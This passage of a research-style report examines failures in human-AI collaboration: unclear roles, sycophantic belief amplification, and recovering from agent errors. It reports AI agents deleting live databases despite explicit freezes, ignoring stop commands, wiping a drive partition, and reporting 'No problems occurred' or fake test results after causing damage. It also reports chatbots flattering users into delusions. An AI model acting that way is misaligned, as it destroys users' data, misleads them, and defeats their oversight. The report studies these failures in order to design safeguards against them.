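Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that some changes could previously be made without it. The Stack noted that AWS didn't specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If engineers could peer-review their own agent's work, the review would again involve only one person.

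### Notre-Dame and the people behind one alarm

Roles can become just as unclear when the machine does very little. In April 2019, a fire-detection system at Notre-Dame Cathedral in Paris sent the message "fire" to the monitoring office. According to Chiodo and colleagues' reconstruction from press reports, the message didn't give the exact location. The employee on duty was unsupervised and on his third day in the job. To avoid false callouts, fire alarms in France don't notify the fire brigade automatically, so he phoned a guard to go and look.

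The guard went up the wrong staircase, to the attic of the sacristy next door. The employee then called his manager, who didn't answer. When the manager eventually called back, he told the guard to go back down and up to the cathedral attic, a climb of about six minutes. By then the fire was raging. The staff called the fire brigade more than 30 minutes after the system had detected the fire.

Formally, this was an endpoint action, because the machine raised one alarm and the human response completed the process. But that response involved three people. The guard had to verify the alarm, the employee had to relay information between the others, and it was apparently unclear whether he could call the brigade without his manager's approval. A diagram of the software would show a single decision point and leave out most of what went wrong.

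The formal definitions allow for several people but don't describe how they pass work to each other. Chiodo and colleagues include "transition failures between different humans" in their longer list of failures. Counting only the exchanges between person and machine can therefore underestimate how complex a process is.

### Mode confusion

Aviation researchers studied a similar problem long before AI agents existed. An autopilot has several modes, such as holding an altitude, following a programmed route or descending at a set rate. Each mode divides the work between pilot and machine differently, and the autopilot makes some mode changes automatically, for example when the aircraft reaches its target altitude. Mode confusion occurs when the pilot believes the autopilot is in one mode but it is in another.

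A pilot who overlooks a mode change can give an instruction that is right for the mode they have in mind but wrong for the actual one. For example, if the same dial sets the angle of descent in one mode and the speed of descent in another, the pilot can enter exactly the intended number and still send the aircraft down much too fast. Sarter and colleagues wrote about such "automation surprises" in 1997.

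Confusion about modes can become confusion about who is in control. In August 2017, the US destroyer John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. According to Crootof and colleagues, the captain had switched an unreliable navigation system to manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer steering between stations without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but in such small type that neither helmsman noticed. When the ship turned unexpectedly, it seemed impossible to steer.

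Pilots of the Boeing 737 Max had inadequate information about the existence and behaviour of MCAS, an automated flight-control system. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing had considered and rejected a warning light to show when MCAS failed to activate. It is hard for pilots to keep track of what is controlling an aircraft if their training doesn't properly cover one of the systems that can control it.

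The problem is harder with AI agents in one respect, because an agent's authority can depend on how it interprets a phrase such as "sort out the details", and no display shows when that interpretation changes. An autopilot, by contrast, has a fixed list of modes that pilots train to use.

Some products have named modes. Kiro's documentation describes a Supervised mode, in which the agent stops after each turn so the user can accept or reject its changes, and an Autopilot mode, in which it works without interruption. In Supervised mode, Kiro may group several edits to the same file into one review, so the user can't tell from the mode's name exactly how much each approval covers.

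### What explicit roles can fix

The obvious remedy is to write down who does what. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) proposes five autonomy levels, each of which assigns four kinds of authority to people or AI systems. Direct experimental evidence that such assignments reduce errors is lacking.

The approval experiment with 80 volunteers offers some indirect support, because people approved fewer unsafe requests when the screen also showed the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps. Knowing what the user had delegated may have helped, but the rule and the log appeared together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

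The incidents show why a written assignment may not be enough. A company founder told Replit's coding agent not to make any changes, but it deleted his live database anyway. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent weighs a prohibition in a prompt against its other instructions, so it can still violate the prohibition. On the John McCain, the screen correctly showed who was steering, but nobody could read it easily. At Notre-Dame, the guard had a clear task but went to the wrong building.

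Software can deny an agent permission to delete a database, end a permission when the task is finished, and require approval from a second account, but it can't ensure that the person approving the change understands it. Permission settings therefore show what someone has delegated much more reliably than whether anyone has verified the change.

Fixed roles also have drawbacks. A second approver has to be available, even if the system fails at three in the morning, and the work may fall on people who have little time to spare. Fortune (2026) reported that an Amazon executive had planned to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Such a rule would leave senior engineers less time for their own work, and the extra reviewing could make them careless.

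Strict role assignments can also hinder collaboration. In the scheme by Feng and colleagues, a collaborator has to be able to take over at any point, but the scheme doesn't specify how the agent should then respond. If every handover required confirmation, each small edit would create another prompt, and people would soon stop reading them.

A rigid order of tasks can be dangerous in an emergency. At Notre-Dame, someone had to confirm the fire before anyone called the brigade, which was reasonable as long as the check went to plan. A time limit would have kept the check and settled who decides if it fails. For example, the employee could have had instructions to call the brigade himself if the guard hadn't reported back within ten minutes. The actual delay was more than 30 minutes, so he would have called at least 20 minutes earlier.

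Most work probably needs fixed roles only for actions that are hard to undo or that commit someone else. The agent arranging the dinner could write to venues and change the menu freely, but only the manager could accept a contract. The agent's access to her email would end once the booking was complete.

To test whether clearer roles improve the work or only make people more confident about who is responsible for it, researchers could give several teams the same agent and task but assign explicit roles to only some of them. At random moments, they could ask each person who is supposed to check the next step, then compare the answers with the errors each team caught and the time it took.

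## How human and AI mistakes reinforce each other

Even when everyone knows who should check the next step, the check does little good if that person has come to share the model's mistake. In a long exchange, this can happen gradually without either the person or the model making a large error. The person's view shapes the question, and the model's reply repeats that view slightly more strongly. The person then moves a little towards the reply, so the next question starts from a stronger view.

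Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) call this "bidirectional belief amplification" in *Technological folie à deux*. They use it to explain how long conversations with chatbots can draw vulnerable people into false beliefs and isolation, but the same loop could also distort ordinary work.

### A simple model of the loop

Suppose a shop owner believes that a supplier delivers late 20% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. She asks a chatbot why the supplier is so unreliable. The chatbot's answer builds on her premise and suggests a figure of 22%. She moves her estimate 30% of the way towards that, to 20.6%, and asks her next question.

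Let b be the person's error, here 10 percentage points. The model returns it as (1 + g)b, and the person moves a fraction a of the way towards the reply. The new error is

b + a[(1 + g)b − b] = (1 + ag)b

With a = 0.3 and g = 0.2, the error grows by 6% each round and is 1.8 times as large after ten rounds. The shop owner now thinks that 28% of deliveries are late. (This is only an illustration. In a real conversation, a and g would change from one reply to the next.)

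If g is negative, the reply is closer to the truth than the person is, and the error shrinks. With g = −0.5 and the same a, it falls to a fifth of its original size after ten rounds. Trusting the model less therefore slows the growth of errors, but it also slows their correction. If the shop owner moved only 10% of the way each time, after ten rounds the exaggerating model would multiply her error by only 1.2, but the correcting model would leave 60% of it in place.

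### Experiments with biased and accurate AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested the steps of this loop in experiments with 1,401 people in total. In one, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time.

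The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. On new groups of faces, it chose "more sad" 65.3% of the time, so a bias of 3 points had become one of 15. The bias grew because the human answers were inconsistent. When answers are hard to predict, a network can improve its score by guessing the slightly more common one. A network trained on random answers with a 3-point bias chose "more sad" every time, while one trained on accurate answers with the same bias added kept it at 3 points.

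Next, 50 new people judged the faces, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Working alone beforehand, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Over 300 rounds with the network, that share rose from 50.7% in the first 50 rounds to 61.4% in the last 50. These figures count only the answers people gave before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so people had learned the bias and weren't just copying. The average shift was 0.84 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of experiment.

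Three more groups of 50 did the same task with a different partner or a different description of it.

| Actual source of the answers | What people were told | Switched their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 |
| AI | Another person | 16.8% | 3.9 |
| Another person | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 |
| Another person | Another person | 11.3% | 0.9 (could be chance) |

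People deferred much more often when they thought they were dealing with an AI. The network's answers also had a separate effect, probably because they were more biased and more consistent than a person's, which made the pattern easier to learn.

Glickman and Sharot ran the chain only once and did not retrain the network on the later participants' more biased answers. Their experiment therefore shows that each step occurs, but not how much the bias would grow over repeated rounds. They also don't know how long the effect lasts.

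In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was travelling to the right. They worked in turn with three simple programs. One was always correct, one gave answers about 25 points too high on average, and one made random errors. With the biased program, people's own estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. With the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Both effects were modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations.

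The effects were larger in two follow-up groups of 50 people who worked with only one program. The biased program shifted estimates by 5.0 points, and the accurate one reduced the average error by 3.6. Both effects increased over time.

Participants said the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was about equal. Someone who feels unaffected by a biased system may therefore be wrong. The experiment also casts doubt on the common advice to form your own opinion before looking at the AI's, because participants did that in every round and their opinions still shifted.

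A test with a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion, gave a similar result. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it showed a White man 85% of the time. After viewing these pictures, people picked a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38.2% of trials, up from 32.4%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

### How an agreeable chatbot can mislead a rational person

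The programs in these experiments did not adjust their output to the person's opinion. A chatbot can, and many chatbots show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and validate what they say. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examined whether sycophancy could mislead even a person who weighs evidence perfectly.

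They simulated a user who wants to know whether vaccines are safe and starts out undecided. The true answer in the simulation is that they are. Each conversation has up to 100 rounds, and each round has four steps:

- The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
- The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
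- With probability π, the chatbot makes whatever claim best supports the user's opinion, true or false. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
- The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reply changes the odds by a factor of 1.5 (0.6/0.4). To become 99% sure of the false answer, the user must receive 12 more misleading replies than accurate ones. Chandra and colleagues call this outcome a catastrophic delusional spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy to measure how often it happened.

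The settings imply a spiral rate below 1% with an impartial chatbot. The rate was 50% with a chatbot that always flattered the user, because she became convinced of whichever opinion she happened to express first. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

A short calculation shows how the loop takes hold. If p is the user's belief in the false answer, the chance that the next reply supports it is

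πp + 0.4(1 − π)

With π = 0.5, this exceeds one half once p is above 60%. One misleading reply at the start raises the user's p from 50% to exactly 60%. After a second misleading reply, further replies will on average push her towards the false answer, even though the chatbot only supports what she has just said and isn't trying to convince her of anything.

The researchers also simulated a chatbot that made random claims instead of flattering ones. When both chatbots invented claims at the same rate, the random one misled these users less often, so errors that follow the user's opinion mislead more than errors unrelated to it.

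Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the number of spirals but didn't eliminate them. When the chatbot has two pieces of evidence to choose from, there is a 64% chance that at least one points the wrong way, so it can usually find a true fact that supports a false belief.

Warning the user that the chatbot might flatter her also helped. She then estimated how often it did so as the conversation went on. Spirals became much rarer, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, the flattery was so obvious that she discounted it. When the researchers combined the remedies, a truthful chatbot misled warned users more often than one that invented claims, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

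Two real cases suggest that suspecting a chatbot of flattery may not be enough to stop a user from spiraling. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. According to the New York Times reports that Chandra and colleagues cite, both men suspected at some point that their chatbot was flattering them but continued to spiral.

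The simulation doesn't show how often this happens to real people. The simulated user's only source of information is the chatbot, while a real person could ask a doctor. She also starts undecided, and spirals are rarer if she starts out leaning towards the truth. For a rough estimate of π, the sycophancy rate, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues that found rates of 50% to 70%, but newer models may differ.

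### Evidence from long conversations

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for this mutual reinforcement in 390,447 real messages between 19 people and their chatbots. Most of the participants came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model classified 15.3% of the people's messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion, meaning an impossible or highly implausible belief.

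The researchers then estimated how much each such message raised the chance of another. In their model, a message's influence starts at a certain strength and fades with every turn. The table gives this strength in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until half has faded | Average over all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
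| Person on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person's earlier messages on their later ones | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

People had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but that effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the person was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two turns it was the stronger one. The largest average effect came from the chatbot's own earlier messages, which is consistent with how models build on their earlier answers in ordinary tasks. The other three average effects are too uncertain to rank.

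A model in which the person and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the data much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the person. This supports the idea of a loop but doesn't prove it. If someone's mental state worsened during an evening for other reasons, delusional messages from both sides would cluster together, and the chatbot's messages would help to predict the person's without causing them. An experiment could separate these explanations, but inducing delusions would be unethical. The sample includes only people with severe experiences, and the analysis didn't measure what happened when a chatbot disagreed.

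**Models can change their replies under pressure.** *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns. Another language model played the user and was told to keep pressing. In one conversation, the user was weighing a secure job against an offer in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra first helped compare the two. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer."

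The user had expressed more frustration but given no new facts about the jobs. In another conversation, with a user who felt misunderstood by their sister, Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding, but after more pressure it called itself a more responsive outlet than "a flawed human conversation". Claude Sonnet 5 first asked a student for ideas but ended up writing the whole essay.

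Such behaviour was common in the tests. The models avoided excessive flattery in only 36.7% of the conversations designed to provoke it, and avoided inviting the user to continue the conversation in 1.7%. The tests probably overstate how common this behaviour is in everyday use, because experts judged the pressure to be significant or extreme in 61 of the 86 conversations they reviewed. Each conversation also received a single verdict, so the rates don't show whether sycophancy rose from turn to turn. Few studies seem to have measured that directly over dozens of turns, and the three conversations show only how replies can deteriorate, not how often they do.

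### Drift and dependency

Over weeks or months, an agent's behaviour can change along with its users' beliefs. Wang and colleagues found accumulated behavioural drift in 56 of their 695 incidents, meaning that the agent gradually moved away from its intended role or from what the user currently wanted. In one case, customers talked an agent based on Claude into giving away goods from a vending business and cutting prices to zero, and the business went broke in three weeks.

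The customers weren't necessarily mistaken, since they benefited from the free goods. So the case shows that repeated pressure can greatly change an agent's decisions, but not that two parties reinforced each other's false beliefs. It also shows why someone should compare the agent's decisions with a fixed standard. A discounted price may look only slightly lower than yesterday's and still be far below what the item cost.

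Wang and colleagues recorded unhealthy dependency in 54 incidents, mostly with low-autonomy systems such as chatbots. People had come to rely on a system for emotional support, judgement or tasks they used to handle themselves. The most serious cases include the death by suicide of a 14-year-old whose relationship with a Character.AI companion had allegedly fuelled an "obsessive attachment". The Tesla driver who had stopped steering was depending on a high-autonomy system.

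Dependency can strengthen the loop because people who rely on a system may move further towards its answers and consult fewer other sources. In the simple model, the error grows 3.1-fold over ten rounds when a is 0.6, compared with 1.8-fold when a is 0.3.

Sycophancy may in turn make people more dependent on AI. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a study by Cheng and colleagues, published in Science in 2026, in which flattering replies made people trust and depend on the AI more. The replies also made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others.

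### When an exchange corrects errors

The same back-and-forth can also reduce mistakes. The accurate program made people better at judging dots, and the simulated user usually learned the truth from an impartial chatbot. When the user questioned the sudden change in GPT-5.6 Terra's advice about the job, the model withdrew the advice, admitted it had been too certain and returned to the trade-offs. The same readiness to give way that had caused the problem helped to fix it, though a user who liked the answer might never have questioned it.

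**Independent evidence.** One condition that decides between growth and correction is whether information enters from outside the conversation. Suppose that in each round the shop owner also sees evidence that removes a share c of her error. The error then changes by a factor of

(1 + ag)(1 − c)

With a = 0.3 and g = 0.2, the error shrinks if c is above about 5.7%. If a is 0.6, c must be above about 10.7%. A small but regular supply of outside facts can therefore stop the error from growing, although someone who depends more on the model needs more of them. The shop owner could also correct the whole error at once by looking up her delivery records.

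**Willingness to disagree.** The model also has to be willing to contradict the person, and the person has to take the contradiction seriously. If the shop owner accepts replies that agree with her and dismisses the rest, *a* is 0.3 when the model exaggerates and zero when it corrects her, so her error can only grow. Mehta and colleagues note that directly contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, so a model that simply objects more may not help the people most at risk.

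Users can make disagreement more likely by asking a question without revealing the answer they expect, because a chatbot can't tailor its reply to an opinion it hasn't been given. This works best in a new conversation, since the old one already contains the user's opinion. For example, the shop owner could ask how to measure a supplier's reliability without mentioning that she thinks this supplier is unreliable.

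Outside evidence helps only if it is independent of the original conversation with the AI. A colleague who asked the same chatbot the same leading question may confirm the shop owner's view without adding any information, just as a second reader may miss the same error as the first.

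## Noticing, stopping and undoing an error partway

As long as the shop owner has only talked about her supplier, looking up the delivery records will correct her mistake. If she has already cancelled the supplier's contract, the records will show her the mistake but won't restore the contract. Recovery from an error partway through a process depends on four conditions:

- Someone sees the error.
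- There is still time to act.
- The attempt to stop the process works.
- Someone can reverse the effect.

The first three are enough to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet. The fourth matters once it has.

Six of the failure modes in the 695 incidents roughly match these conditions. The table shows how many incidents Wang and colleagues assigned to each.

| Condition | Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
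|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sees the error | Limited visibility | 19 | 19 |
| | Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 |
| There is time to act | No timely intervention | 6 | 54 |
| The stop works | Insufficient control | 45 | 36 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 |
| Someone can reverse the effect | No effective repair | 22 | 20 |

These counts aren't rates, and the definitions partly explain the difference between 6 and 54. With low autonomy, the user takes part each time the system contributes, so they usually have a chance to act before anything happens.

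### Why late discovery costs more

Suppose the company's 20-step budget process uses a wrong exchange rate at step 3, and every later step builds on the one before. If someone notices immediately, the machine has to redo one step. If someone notices after step 10, it has to redo eight, and after step 20 it has to redo 18. In general, an error made at step s and noticed after step d requires the machine to redo d − s + 1 steps.

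If the chance of noticing an error is q at each step, starting with the step that contains it, a long process will lose an average of 1/q steps, which is two steps if q is 50% and ten if q is 10%.

An error can also spread to several results at once. If each result feeds into two others, one wrong result has produced 62 more after five stages, and whoever repairs the error has to find all of them.

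Comparing the later tables with each other won't reveal the error, because they all use the same wrong rate.

Once the work is delivered, other people start to rely on it. Deloitte's A$440,000 report to an Australian government department contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. According to Wang and colleagues, an academic outside the firm discovered these errors only after publication.

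### Seeing the error

Software can work well in ordinary use and still contain a serious error. Lovable lets people without technical training build apps by describing what they want. In February 2026, Taimur Khan examined an education app that Lovable had featured on its website and found that the app's access check blocked people who had logged in and admitted those who hadn't.

An app hosted on Lovable let strangers view user data, delete accounts and send bulk emails, according to TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*. The app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*.

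Wang and colleagues write that this flaw shipped in more than 170 apps, but that number comes from an earlier investigation of a different problem. In March 2025, Matt Palmer and Kody Low, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, scanned 1,645 apps featured on Lovable's site. Albergotti (2025) reported in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* that anyone could read information about the users of 170 of them. Those apps' databases had missing or incorrect access rules. The scan tested only homepages, so it could have missed flaws elsewhere.

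A person testing their own app might never see a flaw in its access restrictions. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, describes a site whose restrictions seemed to work when he sent a request as a logged-in user. When he removed the login information from the request, he could read and change the data.

An incomplete automatic check can reassure people and so make them less likely to notice an error. In April 2025, Lovable introduced a security scan for apps. According to the vulnerability report that Albergotti describes, the scan checked whether access controls were switched on, but not whether they were correct. An exposed app could therefore pass the scan, and its owner could stop looking for problems.

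A report of an error also has to reach someone who can fix it. Palmer emailed Lovable on 21 March 2025 and published the flaw on 29 May, saying that the company had made no meaningful repair. He had a commercial interest in criticising a competitor, but another engineer had independently shown in April that he could extract private data from several Lovable sites. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) notes that Lovable disputes the vulnerability, arguing that customers are responsible for protecting their apps' data.

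**Failures that users never mention.** In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for cases in which something went wrong but the user gave no clear sign of it. They took a random sample of 100,000 English conversations, dating from April 2023 to May 2024, from WildChat, a collection of anonymised chats from people who agreed to publication in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. They excluded immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable.

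Language models labelled the conversations in two stages. Three models first checked each turn for 63 signals, such as a user expressing frustration or the chatbot acknowledging a correction. Claude Opus 4.6 then read only a short report of these signals, not the conversation itself, and decided whether the conversation had failed and how visibly. It classified 62,557 conversations as failures. Of these, 79% were invisible, 12% were visible and 9% were mixed.

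Three types were especially common, and each occurred more often than all the visible failures together:

- The walkaway: the user leaves abruptly without explanation.
- The silent mismatch: the chatbot pursues a different goal from the user's, but its answer is plausible enough that neither side mentions the difference.
- The confidence trap: the chatbot gives a wrong answer with complete confidence, and the user accepts it.

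One conversation could belong to several types. Confidence traps often occurred with contradictions, when the chatbot confidently said two incompatible things and the user didn't object.

The 79% figure is a poor measure of how often people overlook errors. In 63% of all the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to complain in a later one. Among failures in conversations with several turns, 50% were invisible. Even in those conversations, some users who didn't complain may have noticed the error and corrected it themselves, or left to look for the answer elsewhere.

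The labels are also uncertain. In a test on 10,000 conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of their decisions about failure, with a kappa of 0.84. But both models read the same signal reports, so they would probably have agreed even if a report was wrong. When they judged the conversations directly, kappa was only 0.62.

Potts and Sudhof also reran 2,000 of the single-message requests on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell substantially, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The second result is hard to interpret because no user replied to the new answers.

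People seem to notice lost files more readily. Zhong and colleagues studied reports of file misuse. Among the reports that said whether the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. These figures probably overstate how often people notice, because users can't report damage they haven't discovered. Security researchers reported the cases in which the user never knew.

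An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for checking the work directly. Of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, 68% say it carried on as if nothing had happened, and another 11% say it made false claims, for example by producing fake test results. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

Users can't check an agent's account of its actions if they can't see those actions. In one such incident, a user asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday computer tasks, to tidy a desktop. The user couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos had disappeared.

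### Time to act

A person can watch every action and still have no chance to intervene. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a car rental software company, along with the backups stored with it. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, the firm that hosted the data.

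The agent had been working on a routine task in a test environment. According to Wang and colleagues, it used an access token that PocketOS had obtained for managing internet domains, but the token also allowed live data to be deleted. Tom's Hardware reports in *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* that Crane blamed both the agent and Railway's infrastructure.

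A person would have had nine seconds to notice the request, understand it, decide it was wrong and find a way to stop it. More careful supervision can't reliably achieve this, so either the agent has to wait before it acts or the system that receives the request has to wait before carrying it out.

Railway later restored the data and broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. This suggests that the delay hadn't previously covered this kind of request. A 48-hour delay gives people two days rather than nine seconds to stop a deletion, but it helps only if someone discovers the deletion within that time.

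People could sometimes stop an error in time if they could see which actions were queued. An attacker got into the control panel of an agent that traded cryptocurrency and queued deceptive instructions to move funds. Nobody saw the instructions until about $106,200 had left the wallet. An alert for each new transfer in the queue might have given the owner time to cancel it.

### A stop that works

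Someone who notices an error in time still needs a way to stop it that works. Citing press reports, Wang and colleagues describe how a director of alignment at Meta watched her agent begin deleting emails from her inbox in bulk. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal agents. She repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and shut down the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

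A stop message becomes part of the text that the agent works from, so it works only if the agent reads it and acts on it. A shutdown ends the program regardless of what the agent would have done next. A reliable stop button therefore has to control the program directly and be available on the device the user gives instructions from.

Stopping a program doesn't undo what it has already set in motion. An Australian telecommunications company had a bot that kept sending technicians to places where nobody needed them, even as staff tried to stop it. Shutting it down would have prevented new dispatches, but someone would still have had to call back the technicians already on the road.

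Stopping at the wrong moment can also leave a task half done. If an agent has taken money from one account but not yet added it to another, stopping there creates a new error. The system has to either finish both actions before it stops or undo the first.

**Prohibitions in a prompt.** Users often try to avoid having to stop an agent by telling it in advance what it must not do. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a founder's live database even though the founder had declared a freeze on all code and actions. The agent later wrote that it had done so "without permission during an active code and action freeze".

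The agent could describe the rule it had broken, but the software did not enforce it. The agent could still run destructive commands, so the database was safe only as long as the agent chose not to run one. If the freeze had removed the agent's permission to change the database, the same command would have failed.

Zhong and colleagues found unfollowed instructions in 56 of the 290 reports. In 38, the agent ignored an instruction it had been given. In 28, the software had dropped the instruction when it shortened a long session to save space. Some reports included both problems. A model that follows instructions more reliably might help with the first problem but not the second, because the dropped instruction is no longer in the model's text.

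Long sessions also make occasional disobedience more likely to matter. If an agent had a hypothetical 99.9% chance of obeying a prohibition each time it applied, and each case were independent, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 cases would be 63%. A prohibition in the prompt can still reduce the number of attempts, but it shouldn't be the only protection for something a company must not lose.

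### Reversing the effect

If prevention fails, recovery depends on what the action left behind. A user asked Google's coding agent, Antigravity, to clear the temporary files of one project. The agent deleted an entire drive partition, according to the incident report that Wang and colleagues cite. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

Zhong and colleagues found that, in reports that described whether recovery was possible, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% was easy to repair. Reports probably overrepresent permanent losses, because a user who restores a file in a minute has little reason to report it.

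Restoring a saved copy can't reverse every effect of an error. If an agent leaks a password, restoring the original file won't make it secret again, although the owner can change the password. Undoing other effects depends on people outside the exchange. While testing what it could do with a gym's booking system, an agent removed another member from a waiting list. When its user asked it to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the member's place.

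Even a correction to a chatbot's output may not last. Microsoft Copilot generated false claims that a German journalist had committed crimes he had reported on. The claims were removed but came back three days later.

**How much reversibility helps.** A short calculation shows when it matters most. Let s be the chance that someone sees the error before recovery becomes impossible. Let p be the chance that this person can still prevent the harm, which requires both enough time and a working stop. Let r be the chance of reversing the harm if prevention fails. The chance of avoiding lasting harm is then

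s[p + (1 − p)r]

Suppose s is 90% but the agent works so fast that p is only 10%. If r is 20%, the chance is about 25%. Raising r to 90% increases it to about 82%, even though the agent is as fast as before. But the result can never exceed s, so an undo button does nothing for an error that nobody discovers. (These figures are only illustrations.)

### Controls between full delegation and shutdown

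In many of the incidents, users could give an agent a task or switch the agent off, but had little control in between. Even companies sometimes had only crude remedies. When Figma's design tool repeatedly reproduced Apple's Weather app, Figma disabled the whole feature. Four kinds of control give people options between letting an agent continue and shutting it off.

| Control | What it does | What it can't do |
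|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the next action while a person looks | Recall an action that has already taken effect |
| Narrowed permissions | Make some actions impossible | Prevent mistakes within the permitted area |
| Staged changes | Keep changes separate until a person accepts them | Hold back effects outside the staging area |
| Snapshots | Preserve earlier states so that someone can return to them | Make a leaked secret private again |

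A pause is most useful just before an action that people can't undo. Narrower permissions can block such an action without anyone having to react. If PocketOS's token had only given access to domains, Railway would have refused the deletion, however fast the agent acted.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that combines all four. When an agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the new version and can keep working with it. At the end, the user reviews the changes and accepts or discards them, and the agent can't accept its own.

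YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files have changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before letting the agent open files in protected places. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses access.

The tests of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. One command was supposed to format some code but also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. It accepted the changes in the remaining three, but the originals were still intact, so a user could have rejected them.

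In one of those three, a command copied a project's source code to another folder and then deleted the original. Claude Code detected the deletion but treated it as a normal part of the task. A change can therefore be seen without being recognised as an error, and the final decision still depends on the reviewer.

The test doesn't show how well people would make that decision, because software answered the prompts and no human reviewed the changes. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code. A user who has to review hundreds of changed files after a long session could easily approve them without reading them, as happens with ordinary approval prompts.

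On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the success rates were almost the same. When changes are reversible, the agent doesn't have to ask before making each one.

Undoing a change requires information that the change may destroy. After an agent has overwritten a file, for example, nobody can reconstruct the old version from the new one. The system has to save the old version before the agent acts, even if the action looks harmless, because nobody knows yet which action will turn out to be the mistake.

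The saved version also has to be out of the agent's reach. Many programmers rely on Git to record earlier versions of a project. But Git doesn't record files the user has told it to ignore, and it usually keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, where an agent can delete it. PocketOS's backups failed for a similar reason, since the request that deleted the database could delete them too.

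The protection has to be part of the system where the action takes effect. YoloFS couldn't have saved PocketOS's database, because the data was on Railway's servers, not on the user's computer. Only a bank can hold a payment for an hour, and only an email service can delay a message after the user has pressed "send".

Such delays can cause problems. A customer who wants a company to erase their personal data may not want it to keep a copy for another 48 hours, and a payment may be too urgent to delay. A company therefore must decide in advance which actions to delay, for how long, and who may skip the delay. If the agent can skip it, the delay doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes.

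## One human decision or many: what comparisons show and where to place them

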